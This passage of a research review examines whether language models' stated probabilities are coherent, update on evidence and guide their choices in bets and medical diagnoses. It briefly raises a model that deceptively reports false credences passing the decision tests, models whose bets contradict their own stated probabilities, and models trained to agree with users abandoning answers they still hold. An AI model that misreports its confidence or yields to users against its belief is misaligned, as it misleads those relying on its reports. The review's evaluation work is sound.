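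### A regular distortion in older models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked two GPT and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. One was

$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B).$$

The average error depended on how many more terms the sum added than subtracted. Sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms came out near zero, and those with more added terms came out too high, as they do for people.

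A simple distortion predicts this. Zhu and Griffiths borrowed a psychological model in which a person estimates a probability from a few imagined cases and then moves the estimate towards 0.5. On average, the reports are

$$r = (1 - 2\lambda)c + \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is larger when the person imagines fewer cases or starts with a stronger pull towards 0.5. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, a credence of 0.25 becomes 0.3 and a credence of 0.75 becomes 0.7, so the complement rule still holds. Two horses now add up to 0.6, while the pair gets 0.5. The excess is always $\lambda$ for one extra positive term and $2\lambda$ for two, whatever the credences are.

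On average, this looks like one fixed distortion, although averages over 24 pairs could hide errors that cancel out. It is less clear where the distortion arises. Zhu and Griffiths assume that the models report their estimates truthfully, so the distortion must be in the estimates. But the same formula would describe a model that has undistorted credences and habitually reports cautious numbers. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu and Yan (2025) extracted probabilities from models' internal representations. These were close to the true probabilities and more coherent than the reported ones, but the extraction method itself enforced the complement rule.

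### Negation and additivity in newer models

Newer models can obey the complement rule and still break other laws of probability. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) had GPT-5 judge who would win various American states in the 2020 election. Its probabilities for complementary events added up to 1 almost perfectly, but it sometimes rated two results together as more probable than one of them alone, which no increasing scale can produce. GPT-5 never rated the combination above both of its parts, so the errors had a pattern and "disorder" may be too strong a word for them.

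Li, He and Li's *Beyond Calibration* (2026) studied how wording affects coherence. They used 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three. In some, for example, the task was to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each item, they asked separately whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was Y or Z. One of the systems they tested was Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability instead of text.

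Coherent answers must average 1/3 for "X" and 2/3 for "Y or Z". Jev's averages were about 0.38 and 0.62, and Zhu and Griffiths's formula would give both with $\lambda$ at 0.13 or 0.14. The fit can't be exact, because some of Jev's answers were more extreme than the formula allows. But "not X", which describes the same event as "Y or Z", averaged 0.67, almost exactly right. On individual questions, the answers to these two wordings differed by 0.06 on average. A fixed scale can't explain this difference, though a separate distortion for each form of question might.

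Li and colleagues also tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. When they read its probability of answering "yes", the probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to 0.74 on average, and the model rejected both in 196 of 480 pairs. When they asked it to write a probability, the average sum was 1.05. The first sum is below 1 and the second is above it, so the two measures can't share a scale, and an evaluator who corrected one would learn nothing about how to correct the other.

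Another approach measures the total inconsistency in a set of answers by the profit from a Dutch book, a set of bets that wins money whatever happens. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges for a share's return, but 0.8167 to the combined range. Someone who bought bets on the two parts and sold a bet on the whole at those prices would gain about 0.033 for certain. A curved scale could explain any one gap of this kind. However, irrelevant details in the prompt should change neither the credences nor the scale, yet they could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold, which suggests disorder. Andrews and Sarkar add that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to its beliefs.

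Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven recent models to reason about an unknown factor. In one problem, a model reads reports about whether a factory will close and must judge whether one source, a newspaper, is careful. The correct probabilities are 0.258 that the newspaper is careful, 0.114 that the factory closes if it is, and 0.374 that the factory closes if it isn't. The overall probability of closure must then be

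$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 \approx 0.307.$$

Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation and checked whether the model's figures fitted together in this way. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer differed from the calculated one by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro made larger errors that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. These errors varied from problem to problem and showed little tendency to go in the same direction, so Potash concludes that no fixed correction would remove them.

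That conclusion needs more evidence, because a single curve can also produce errors that vary between problems. For example, the scale $3c^2 - 2c^3$ lowers 0.25 and raises 0.75. In Potash's other results, the models' separate probabilities for the states of the unknown factor typically summed to within 0.02 of 1, and some of these factors had three states. All seven models were also nearly exact on problems that required only calculation. A distorted scale would have spoiled those answers too, so the larger errors look like disorder in the judgments.

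Coherence also depends on whether a model's earlier answers are in its context. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for probabilities of related future events. Across separate chats, the answers broke the law under test in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and law. Within one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers broke it in 10% of scenarios and Gemma-4-31B's in one out of 30. A fixed scale would have caused the same violations in both settings. Separate chats are the better test of stable credences, because a model with "70%" for a claim in its context can work out "30%" for the denial without using any belief about the event.

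Coherent reports, like calibrated ones, can be uninformative. Li and colleagues note that a system would pass all their tests by answering 1/3 to every question about one of their labels and 2/3 to every question about its complement.

### Updating on evidence

Coherence also governs how credences should change with new evidence. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of evidence, and compared stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers. Supporting evidence raised all three measures. GPT-3.5's stated confidence on science questions, for example, rose from 0.85 to 0.94. But an unrelated passage, which should have made no difference, lowered it from 0.85 to 0.71. When a passage gave the right answer but based it on guesswork or vague memory, token probabilities and agreement rose slightly,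 while stated confidence did not change significantly.

The drop in confidence is some evidence of disorder, because no increasing scale can turn an unchanged credence into a lower report. But the models reported confidence in whatever answer they gave, and the unrelated passages also reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy from 67% to 53%, so it must have changed some of its answers. Part of the drop may therefore come from comparing credences in different claims.

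Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, avoided this problem by following fixed pairs of claims. They measured, for example, how much more probable a base model made "Jane Austen" than "William Shakespeare" as a speaker's favourite author, before and after the speaker mentioned a preference for social observers. Bayes' theorem relates the two:

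$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the model makes the remark if the favourite is Austen than if it is Shakespeare.

Every model changed its odds too little on average. For Llama 3.1 8B, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 8 multiplied them by about 2.6. This shared tendency resembles a fixed distortion, but even in the models that fitted best, a straight line left about 45% of the variation in the updates unexplained. The distortion can't simply be the same exponent applied to all of a model's probabilities, because that would change both sides of the equation equally. Random error in the measured likelihood ratios would also make the updates look too small.

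In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (2025), Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues asked seven chat models how likely patients were to have diabetes, first giving them some of each patient's measurements and then adding the rest. They compared the second answer with the one implied by applying Bayes' theorem to the model's other answers. The typical gap ranged from about 0.24 to 0.5. In every model except GPT-4o, the second answer predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, despite using more information. This suggests disorder, but a scale that exaggerates credences could explain part of it. Extra evidence often leads to more extreme credences, and exaggeration makes errors in those especially damaging to accuracy.

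Some of the disorder may come from how models report their beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in the early rounds of strategic games, belief updates measured inside the models were closer to Bayes' theorem than the updates the models stated. Internal estimates aren't fully coherent either. Those in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) almost never met all of the paper's constraints exactly.

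Models that reason before answering do much better when a problem supplies the numbers. Filbry and colleagues invented families of proteins and gave models the initial probability of each family and the chances of various test results. Without reasoning, the models' updates went wrong after a few results. With reasoning, recent models calculated the correct probabilities almost exactly, apart from occasional arithmetic errors. Here the evaluator knows what the model has calculated and can see that it uses percentages literally. She can't assume that it does the same when it states its confidence in a historical date, because it has made no such calculation.

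## Whether stated probabilities guide the model's choices

Coherence tests compare a model's stated probabilities with one another, so a model could pass them by doing arithmetic on numbers that don't affect anything else it does. If a stated 90% expresses a real credence, that credence should also affect what the model recommends, bets on or declines to answer.

A choice depends on what the chooser wants as well as on what it believes. A doctor can consistently put a patient's chance of cancer at 10% and still order a test, because missing a cancer is much worse than running an unnecessary test. Economists who measure beliefs often pay people for accuracy and assume that they prefer more money to less. A similar assumption is hard to justify for a language model. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* therefore compares models' stated probabilities with their decisions without assuming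 any particular preferences.

### Two separate conversations

The method requires cases in which the researchers know the outcome, such as patient records. They describe a patient to the model, without revealing whether he has a certain disease, and ask for the probability that he has it. In a new conversation, they give the same description and ask for a diagnosis. For each case, they then have the stated probability $p$, the action $a$, and the true state $\theta$, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if he doesn't.

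In experiments with people, stating a belief can change the choices they make afterward. Asking a model for its choice in a new conversation removes that influence, as separate conversations do in tests of coherence.

### Choices that are roughly rational

An ideally rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the researchers use a broader class of agents called perturbed utility maximisers. Let $u(a,\theta)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $\theta$, and let $q_a$ be the probability that the agent takes action $a$. The agent picks these probabilities to maximise

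$$\sum_a q_a \big[\,p\,u(a,1) + (1-p)\,u(a,0)\,\big] - C(q).$$

The first part is the expected utility at credence $p$. The second part, $C$, is a strictly convex function that allows for imperfect or variable choice. With one common version of $C$, the choice probabilities follow the softmax formula, which also turns a network's scores into token probabilities. With this version, if diagnosing the disease has an expected utility one unit higher than not diagnosing it, the agent diagnoses it 73% of the time. Another version penalises departures from default behaviour, as many post-training methods do.

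In this definition, the utility can depend on the action and on whether the patient is ill, but not on the patient's description. Otherwise, an evaluator could explain any behaviour without reference to the model's beliefs, by assuming a utility function that favours diagnosing exactly the patients the model diagnoses.

### Does the decision contain information that the report leaves out?

For any agent of this kind, the description affects the choice only through the agent's credence. Among patients for whom the agent has the same credence, its actions should therefore be independent of who is really ill ($a \perp \theta \mid p$).

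Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of having a disease, then diagnoses it in 40 of them. If 18 of those 40 have the disease (45%), compared with 12 of the other 60 (20%), the model has diagnosed patients who were more likely to have it than others given the same probability. The stated probability therefore can't fully describe the beliefs behind the model's decisions.

This test does not require accurate reports, so the model would pass even if 70% of the patients in both groups were ill. Caution about losses can't explain a failure, because the researchers prove that the condition also holds for agents who weigh losses more heavily than gains.

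A failure may have less troubling explanations, however. The model may be rounding. Dai and Wang found that models use few distinct percentages, and a model that writes "30%" for every credence from 0.25 to 0.35 may still act on the finer differences. The model may also reach a different credence in each conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then took several probability reports from each line of reasoning. Differences between the lines of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the reports on a case. If credence varies between conversations, a number from one is a noisy measure of the credence behind a decision in another, and the decision will contain extra information even if the model reports sincerely both times.

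### Do the choices follow the numbers?

An agent that reported random numbers and acted at random would pass the first test, because its actions would reveal nothing about who was ill. The second test requires choices to shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Let $d_a = u(a,1) - u(a,0)$, which measures how much better action $a$ is when the patient is ill than when he is well. For every pair of stated probabilities $p < p'$, the condition is

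$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a \le \sum_a q_a(p')\,d_a.$$

As the stated probability of illness rises, the model must move towards actions that are relatively better for ill patients.

The researchers don't know the values of $d_a$, so they check whether any values would satisfy the condition:

1. They sort the cases by stated probability into five groups of about the same size.
2. They calculate how often the model takes each action in each group.
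3. They look for values of $d_a$ between 0 and 1 that make the smallest increase from one group to the next as large as possible. They call this increase $\hat\gamma$ and leave out neighbouring groups with identical choices.

For example, suppose there are two possible actions and the model diagnoses the disease in 10%, 30%, 60%, 70% and 95% of cases in the five groups. The increases are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.25, so $\hat\gamma$ is 0.1. A negative $\hat\gamma$ means that no set of preferences makes the choices move consistently with the stated numbers.

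### Why these two tests are enough

The paper also proves that the two tests cover everything this kind of data can show. If the stated probabilities, actions and outcomes satisfy both conditions, they could have come from a roughly rational agent that believes exactly what it reports. The proof constructs such an agent:

1. By a theorem of the mathematician R. Tyrrell Rockafellar, the second condition guarantees that some convex function $C$ makes the observed choice frequencies the best ones at each stated probability.
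2. The constructed agent takes the stated probability as its credence and chooses with those frequencies.
3. The first condition says that the model's choices are unrelated to the outcome once its stated probability is known. This is also true of the constructed agent, so the two produce the same combinations of report, action and outcome equally often.

(In this construction $C$ may be convex without being strictly convex, a slightly weaker requirement than in the original definition.)

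A false report can pass both tests, and even a more sophisticated analysis of the same data couldn't catch it unless the evaluator assumed something about the model's preferences. The researchers therefore describe a pass as closer to a failure to refute the report than to proof that the model believes it. A model that is good enough at deception could also pass.

### Results from four diagnosis tasks

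The researchers used records of structural heart disease and diabetes, and two probability models that a paediatric expert had built for childhood fever and infant crying. They tested GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning levels, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, with five repetitions. Each language model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. To measure the size of the failures, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict who was ill from the stated probability, then checked how much its squared error fell when they added the language model's decision as an input.

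| Model | Average fall in prediction error | Average $\hat\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 |

The researchers conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models, which is true on average but not on every task. For heart disease, the decision reduced the prediction error by 10% for GPT-5 at high reasoning and by 22% for DeepSeek R1. For diabetes, it made almost no difference except with Llama, where the reduction was about 30%.

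On the second test, nine of the 16 combinations showed a clear increase at every step, and six were compatible with no increase at some step. In the remaining one, the fever task, Llama's choices clearly violated even the weaker requirement that they never move the wrong way. Llama also had the highest $\hat\gamma$, on infant crying. The size of $\hat\gamma$ is a poor guide to quality, because it depends on the smallest step. A model that switches sharply from one diagnosis to another at a single threshold may change very little at every other step, and its $\hat\gamma$ will then be near zero.

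The decisions were also closer to verbal answers than the theory suggests. The prompt told the model to answer "Yes" if the patient was "likely" to have the condition, so its diagnosis depended partly on how it understood "likely". An evaluator comparing a percentage with an action would do better to describe the action without uncertainty words.

In another check, the researchers told the models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error, a rule under which an agent does best by reporting its true credence. This changed the numbers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek about as much as asking again did. Llama's numbers typically moved by 0.22, about twice their ordinary variation, so its reports depended much more on how the request was framed than the other models' did.

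### Why "80%" could still mean 0.6

The two main tests can show that a report leaves out information, but they can't show what number the report stands for. This is a deduction from the paper's propositions and not one of its reported results. Let $g$ again be the model's convention of expression, which can be any strictly increasing function, and suppose that only two states are possible:

- **First test.** Two patients get the same report exactly when the model has the same credence in both. Grouping patients by report or by credence therefore gives the same groups, and the decisions contain the same amount of extra information.
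- **Second test.** The condition depends only on which of two probabilities is larger, and $g$ preserves the order. The five groups contain the same patients as before, so $\hat\gamma$ doesn't change.

Two models could therefore get identical results even if one writes "80%" for a credence of 0.6 and the other writes it for a credence of 0.8. Suppose both recommend treatment whenever they would write 80% or more. The second model is more reluctant to recommend treatment, because it requires a credence of 0.8 rather than 0.6, but the data don't show which of the two models an evaluator is testing.

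A model that stated its probabilities on a reversed scale would still pass the tests. If it wrote "20%" for a credence of 0.8, it would look like an agent that prefers wrong diagnoses, and the tests allow any preferences. Assuming that the model prefers correct diagnoses would rule out a reversed scale, but not a stretched one.

The same argument explains another of the paper's results. The first test still failed after the researchers recalibrated the stated probabilities with a method that never reverses their order, because rescaling the probabilities can't add information they didn't contain.

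One other test in the paper does depend on the scale. It applies the law of iterated expectation, the rule that Potash used for the factory closure, to a fact that the patient's description leaves out, such as the result of a heart tracing. The language models typically departed much further from this rule than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities did. No model was consistently best, and doing well on the decision tests did not guarantee doing well on this one. Either a distorted scale or incoherent credences could cause some of these errors, and we can't determine which from the decision tests.

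### What known payoffs would add

An evaluator who knows what the model stands to gain or lose can recover the scale. Suppose a bet pays $r$ points if a claim is true and costs 1 point if it is false. An agent that wants as many points as possible on average should accept when $rc - (1-c)$ is positive, which means when

$$c > \frac{1}{r+1}.$$

By changing $r$, the evaluator can narrow down the credence without asking for a percentage:

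| Points gained if the claim is true | Worth accepting above | Model with credence 0.60 | Model with credence 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | accepts | accepts |
| 1 | 0.50 | accepts | accepts |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | declines | accepts |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | declines | accepts |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | declines | declines |

If both models describe the claim as "likely", their bets show that they use the word for different credences.

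Smolin and Wilder ran an experiment of this type with nine models. The cases were patients who might have chronic kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which one player might be a secret enemy, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. Each bet won 2, 4, 9 or 19 points or lost 1, so it was worth accepting if the probability of winning was above 33.3%, 20%, 10% or 5%, respectively. In two other versions, the prompt gave the threshold as a percentage or gave how many times worse one kind of error was than the other.

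The researchers then estimated each model's threshold, the credence at which it switched from one action to the other. They used the model's stated probabilities as the scale, so a threshold of 0.2 means that the model switched at cases for which it typically reports 20%. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they show in detail, switched close to the right threshold in all three versions. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further off. Models often had a higher threshold for a bet than for an equivalent choice, but this effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

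The bets and error costs are better evidence about the scale than the stated thresholds. A model that used "20%" for a credence of 0.1 might also understand a threshold of "20%" as 0.1, and the two distortions would cancel out. The bets and error costs are given only in points and ratios. If a model also switches at the correct reported percentage in those cases, the simplest explanation is that it uses percentages literally and tries to maximise its points. The evidence covers only thresholds from 5% to 33%, so it tells us little about "80%" or "90%".

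The prompts also asked the model to reason before choosing. It may have written down a probability, calculated $1/(r+1)$ and compared the two. The stated probability would then clearly have guided the choice, but this wouldn't show that the model had that credence before it wrote the number.

### Payoffs that exist only in the prompt

Unlike a person who bets money, a model loses nothing when it loses 10 points in a prompt, and it may not treat the points as worth having. It might also decline to bet on a patient's illness because its training discourages such bets. Its choice would then reflect a reporting policy rather than its estimate of the odds.

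There is strong evidence that small models can ignore stated payoffs. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion weights on general knowledge questions. The prompt offered 1 point for a correct answer, none for a wrong one and $t$ points for abstaining, so a model should answer only when its credence in its answer is above $t$. When the prompt also told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points as $t$ rose from 0.5 to 0.9, although it should have risen. By contrast, adding that instruction raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91% when $t$ was 0.75.

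The models might have had no usable credences, so Moon also gave them the probability that a proposed answer was correct, which they only had to compare with $t$. They averaged 0.037 on a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring $t$. A model's choices can therefore be uninformative about its credence just because it fails to apply the payoffs. Larger models may do better. Moon cites a test in which four frontier models abstained more as $t$ rose, though at $t = 0.75$ and 0.9 they scored less than they would have by always abstaining.

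Before any betting test, an evaluator should offer the model bets on events with known odds, such as drawing a red ball from a described urn, and see whether it accepts the right ones. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) adds that choices can be treated as stable preferences only if the value of an option doesn't depend on its label. If a model accepts a bet when it is option A but declines the same bet when it is option B, it is responding to the letter rather than to the value of the bet.

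Researchers can also ask a model to place a bet instead of stating a percentage. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) describes stakes in a pretend prediction market as a separate, numerical way to express confidence without ambiguous hedges. Software can use a stake more easily than "I'm not entirely sure", but the stake is still a number the model writes, and the evaluator has to find out what convention the model follows in choosing it.

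### Bets on future events

Pal and colleagues compared models' confidence with their bets. They asked seven models to estimate the likelihood of events in 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all opened after the models' training data ended. They recorded the probabilities the models stated, and the token probabilities of "T" and "F" when the models had to answer true or false. In a separate prompt, they gave each model the market's probability and $100 of pretend money, and asked it to bet.

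The right side of the bet depends on whether the model's credence $c$ is above or below the market's probability $m$. In one version the model had to maximise the logarithm of its money, which leads to a formula known as the Kelly criterion. If $c$ is greater than $m$, the best fraction to bet on "Yes" is

$$\frac{c-m}{1-m}.$$

A model with a credence of 0.554 and a market at 0.454 should bet about $18.

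The models often bet on the side that was unfavorable by their own stated probabilities. Their bets matched their reports at most 79% of the time in any setting, and the GPT models' bets matched less than half the time. Random betting would match about half the time, so a lower rate points to some systematic difference between the reporting and betting prompts. Most models could handle the betting task itself, since all but Gemma chose the right side when they bet on a fair coin at skewed odds. Each model also bet in fairly consistent directions under the two betting goals, with a correlation of about 85–90%.

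One difference is that the model saw the market price only when it bet, and a crowd's forecast is good evidence. Another is that the betting prompt Pal and colleagues reproduce has a sample calculation only for a "Yes" bet, with the model's probability 0.1 above the market's, whereas the coin prompt gave an example for each side. A model that relied on the sample could bet on "Yes" too often.

The comparison also assumes that the reported numbers are literal credences. Suppose the market is at 0.7 and the model's credence is 0.6, so it correctly bets on "No". If its convention is to report 0.6 as "80%", Pal and colleagues would count the bet as inconsistent. They would do the same if the model gave "T" a token probability of 0.95 because it had learned to answer with its best guess. The tests in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* have the opposite weakness, because they can't detect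 a distorted scale. Bets can expose the distortion, but an evaluator can't tell it from a failure to act on beliefs without checking whether one fixed correction removes the mismatches.

Pal and colleagues also tested a choice that involves no payoffs. They challenged a model's answers, for example by telling it an answer was wrong, and checked whether it kept its more confident answers more often. A score of 1 means that it did so perfectly and −1 that it did the reverse. With confidence measured by token probabilities, GPT-4o scored 0.84, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44 and Llama 3.1 8B only 0.04. Llama scored 0.59 when confidence was measured by agreement among repeated answers, so its result depends on the measure. Like the diagnosis tests, this one uses only the ranking of the confidence scores. Training to agree with users could also make a model give up an answer it still believes.

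*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a similarly simple choice, in which the model sees its earlier answer and either commits to it or abstains.

### Inferring preferences from choices

An evaluator who takes the stated probabilities as given can work backwards from a model's choices to its preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, using the same models and four medical conditions as *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They estimated how heavily each model seemed to penalize a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferred decision by finding the penalties that best explained its choices. They then checked how often its decision was the best one given those penalties and its stated probability. They also asked the models to describe their own penalties.

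| Model | Match using the costs it described | Match using inferred costs | Match using inferred costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |

The last column is the most informative about whether stated probabilities guide choices. The researchers took the number that the model had stated in another conversation and added it to the prompt for the decision. GPT-5 at high reasoning then made the predicted choice every time, compared with 75% of the time without the number. A stated probability can evidently guide a capable model's choice when it is in front of the model. When it isn't, the choice depends partly on something else. (The researchers estimated the costs afresh for each type of prompt, and some models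 deferred in nearly every case when they had no number, which makes their choices easier to match.)

Adding a probability to the prompt also changed the models' apparent preferences. They deferred less, as though they had become more averse to deferring. When the researchers supplied the true probabilities, they first predicted the benefit by assuming that only the model's beliefs would change, and these predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual benefit. The correlation rose to 0.75 when they also allowed the inferred preferences to change. An evaluator therefore can't assume that putting a number in the prompt changes only a model's credence.

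Explicit instructions about penalties usually moved the models' choices in the right direction, though often by too little or too much, and sometimes moved them in the wrong direction. This is another reason to be cautious about bets with stated payoffs.

The inferred costs depend on taking the model's stated probabilities literally. If a model diagnoses an illness whenever it reports at least 20%, the implied cost of a missed illness is four times that of a false alarm. If "20%" expresses a credence of 0.4, the ratio is only 1.5. Yamin and colleagues added random noise to the stated probabilities to test the effect of errors, and the typical cost ratio changed by no more than 2.5%. But random noise tends to average out over many cases, while a distorted scale pushes every estimate in a consistent direction. Such a distortion could therefore explain part of the gap between the costs the models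 described and the costs inferred from their choices, and the models' descriptions may be more accurate than that gap suggests.

### Stated reasons and "superficial belief"

A model may also act on stable priorities that it can't fully describe. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. In one set of problems, the options were drugs rated on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the model had to choose one and name the attribute that had mattered most.

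From 400 such problems in each of three subjects, the researchers estimated a weight $\beta_f$ for each attribute $f$. If $d_f$ is the number of levels by which option A beats option B on that attribute, the probability $P$ of choosing A follows

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f.$$

Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and safety 0.8, and the other terms are zero. If drug A is one level more effective but two levels less safe, the sum is $1.2 - 1.6 = -0.4$, so the model should choose A about 40% of the time. The formula's predicted choice is therefore B, and safety is the attribute that most favours B.

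On new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of the choices, averaged over eight versions of four models. The model named the same leading attribute as the formula in 61.0% of cases. Some mismatches are unsurprising, because two attributes can matter almost equally. In the quarter of cases where the leading attribute was least distinct, the two attributes differed 42% of the time, compared with 11% where it was most distinct.

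Freedman and Toni then compared the two accounts in 314 cases where they disagreed. Removing the attribute identified by the formula changed the model's choice 59% of the time, while removing the one the model had named changed it 36% of the time. But the models weren't naming attributes at random. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as packaging symmetry, the models named it in no more than 0.3% of cases.

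The researchers call this pattern "superficial belief". The term draws on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view that whether a system believes something depends on stable patterns in its outward behaviour, regardless of its internal workings. The researchers make only a weak claim, because the choices were artificial and the models' priorities were not fully stable when the order of the attributes changed.

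The weights also look more like preferences than credences. A large weight on safety could reflect a belief that safer drugs help patients more over five years, or a preference for safety itself. The instruction was to choose the option with the best five-year outcome, so if the model followed it, the weight more likely reflects a belief. Either way, the experiment is evidence that a model can have a stable disposition to choose and describe that disposition only partly correctly. So a model whose stated confidence matches its choices poorly may still have a stable credence that it reports badly.

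## Changing the wording or the evidence while holding the other fixed

Either an unusual convention or an unusual credence can often explain a model's reports and choices. An evaluator who can run experiments can also tell them apart by changing the rule for expressing an answer while keeping the evidence fixed, then changing the evidence while keeping the rule fixed. If the model has a credence and expresses it by a convention, changing the rule should affect only the convention, and changing the evidence should affect only the credence.

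### A two-way experiment

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator asks three models how sure they are that a drug is safe. She gives them either a summary of a small trial or that summary plus the good results of a large one. The models answer in ordinary percentages and then, in new conversations, on a reversed scale where 0 means certainly safe and 100 means certainly unsafe.

| Scale | Model | Small trial only | Large trial added |
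|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A, B and C | 60 | 85 |
| Reversed | A | 40 | 15 |
| Reversed | B | 60 | 85 |
| Reversed | C | 70 | 75 |

Each model's results form a two-by-two table, made up of the shared row and its own.

Model A follows the new rule. Subtracting its reversed answers from 100 gives 60 and 85 again, so its apparent credence changes with the trials but not with the scale. Model B keeps its old convention despite the new rule.

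Model C's answers fit neither account. If it followed the rule, its credences would be 0.30 and 0.25, so good news about the drug would have lowered its confidence. If it ignored the rule, it should have answered 60 and 85. It also can't be switching between the two, because its average for the small trial would then lie between 40 and 60. It may have misapplied the reversed scale, the instruction may have changed its credence about the drug, or it may have no stable credence.

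With many claims, a stricter test is possible. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the model's conventions under the two rules. If the same credence lies behind both reports, then

$$r_2 = g_2\big(g_1^{-1}(r_1)\big),$$

so a plot of one report against the other should give a single curve for claims on every subject. Scatter that random sampling can't explain would show that the credence or one of the conventions is unstable.

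Like the complement rule, even a perfect curve does not show how large the credence is, because a model that writes "85" for a credence of 0.6 could write "15" on the reversed scale. The experiment can reveal a habit tied to particular numbers, such as the preference for round numbers that Dai and Wang found on unusual scales. It would not detect a model that always overstated its confidence under both rules.

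### Swapped labels and opposite answers

The best-known experiment with swapped labels is now mainly of historical interest. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) used in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from worked examples in its prompt. In one task the examples were sentences labelled "positive" or "negative", and they swapped the labels so that praise counted as "negative". They scored the answers by the original labels, so a model that followed the swap would score below 50%.

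Averaged over several tasks, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Swapping every answer would have given 9.7%. Assuming the model swapped right and wrong answers equally often, it followed the new labels about 84% of the time. Small models mostly kept to the labels' ordinary meanings. Since the sentences had not changed, the natural explanation for the larger model's answers is that it adopted a new convention.

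Google's Flan-PaLM models, which are PaLM models further trained to follow instructions, resisted the swapped labels. None scored below chance, while the original PaLM models' accuracy fell as low as 31%. But the Flan-PaLM models were better than the originals at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar". For a chat model that resists swapped labels, a new code word may therefore be a fairer test than a familiar word with its meaning reversed.

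*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) helps to explain the resistance. It compares four versions of the same prompt, including one with the labels "animal" and "food" and one with those labels exchanged. In three base models with 3 to 4 billion weights, the examples and the words' ordinary meanings had effects of similar size on the model's preference between the labels. In log odds, the examples contributed 2.7 to 2.9 and the meanings 2.2 to 2.7. Effects of 2.8 and 2.5, for example, add up to odds of about 200 to 1 when the labels are normal. When the labels are exchanged, the same effects nearly cancel, leaving odds of about 1.35 to 1, so the model's answers barely follow the new rule even though it has learned it.

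Size alone doesn't determine whether a model can learn swapped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) also concludes that small models can't flip their labels, but *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that some models with just over a billion weights could learn swapped labels on text-understanding tasks. The number of examples matters too. The model in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) needed substantially more examples to swap labels than to adopt a character.

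A direct instruction with very few examples can change a model's answers. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. A model that had lost these facts would have scored about 50%, so Gemma must still have been using them to pick the wrong answers.

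On questions about whether the model was conscious, however, accuracy fell only from 86.4% to 45.5%. A complete reversal would have brought it down to 13.6%. A model may not follow a new rule equally well on every subject, so an evaluator should first test the rule on questions about the same subject whose answers the model clearly knows.

### Hedges inserted in the prompt

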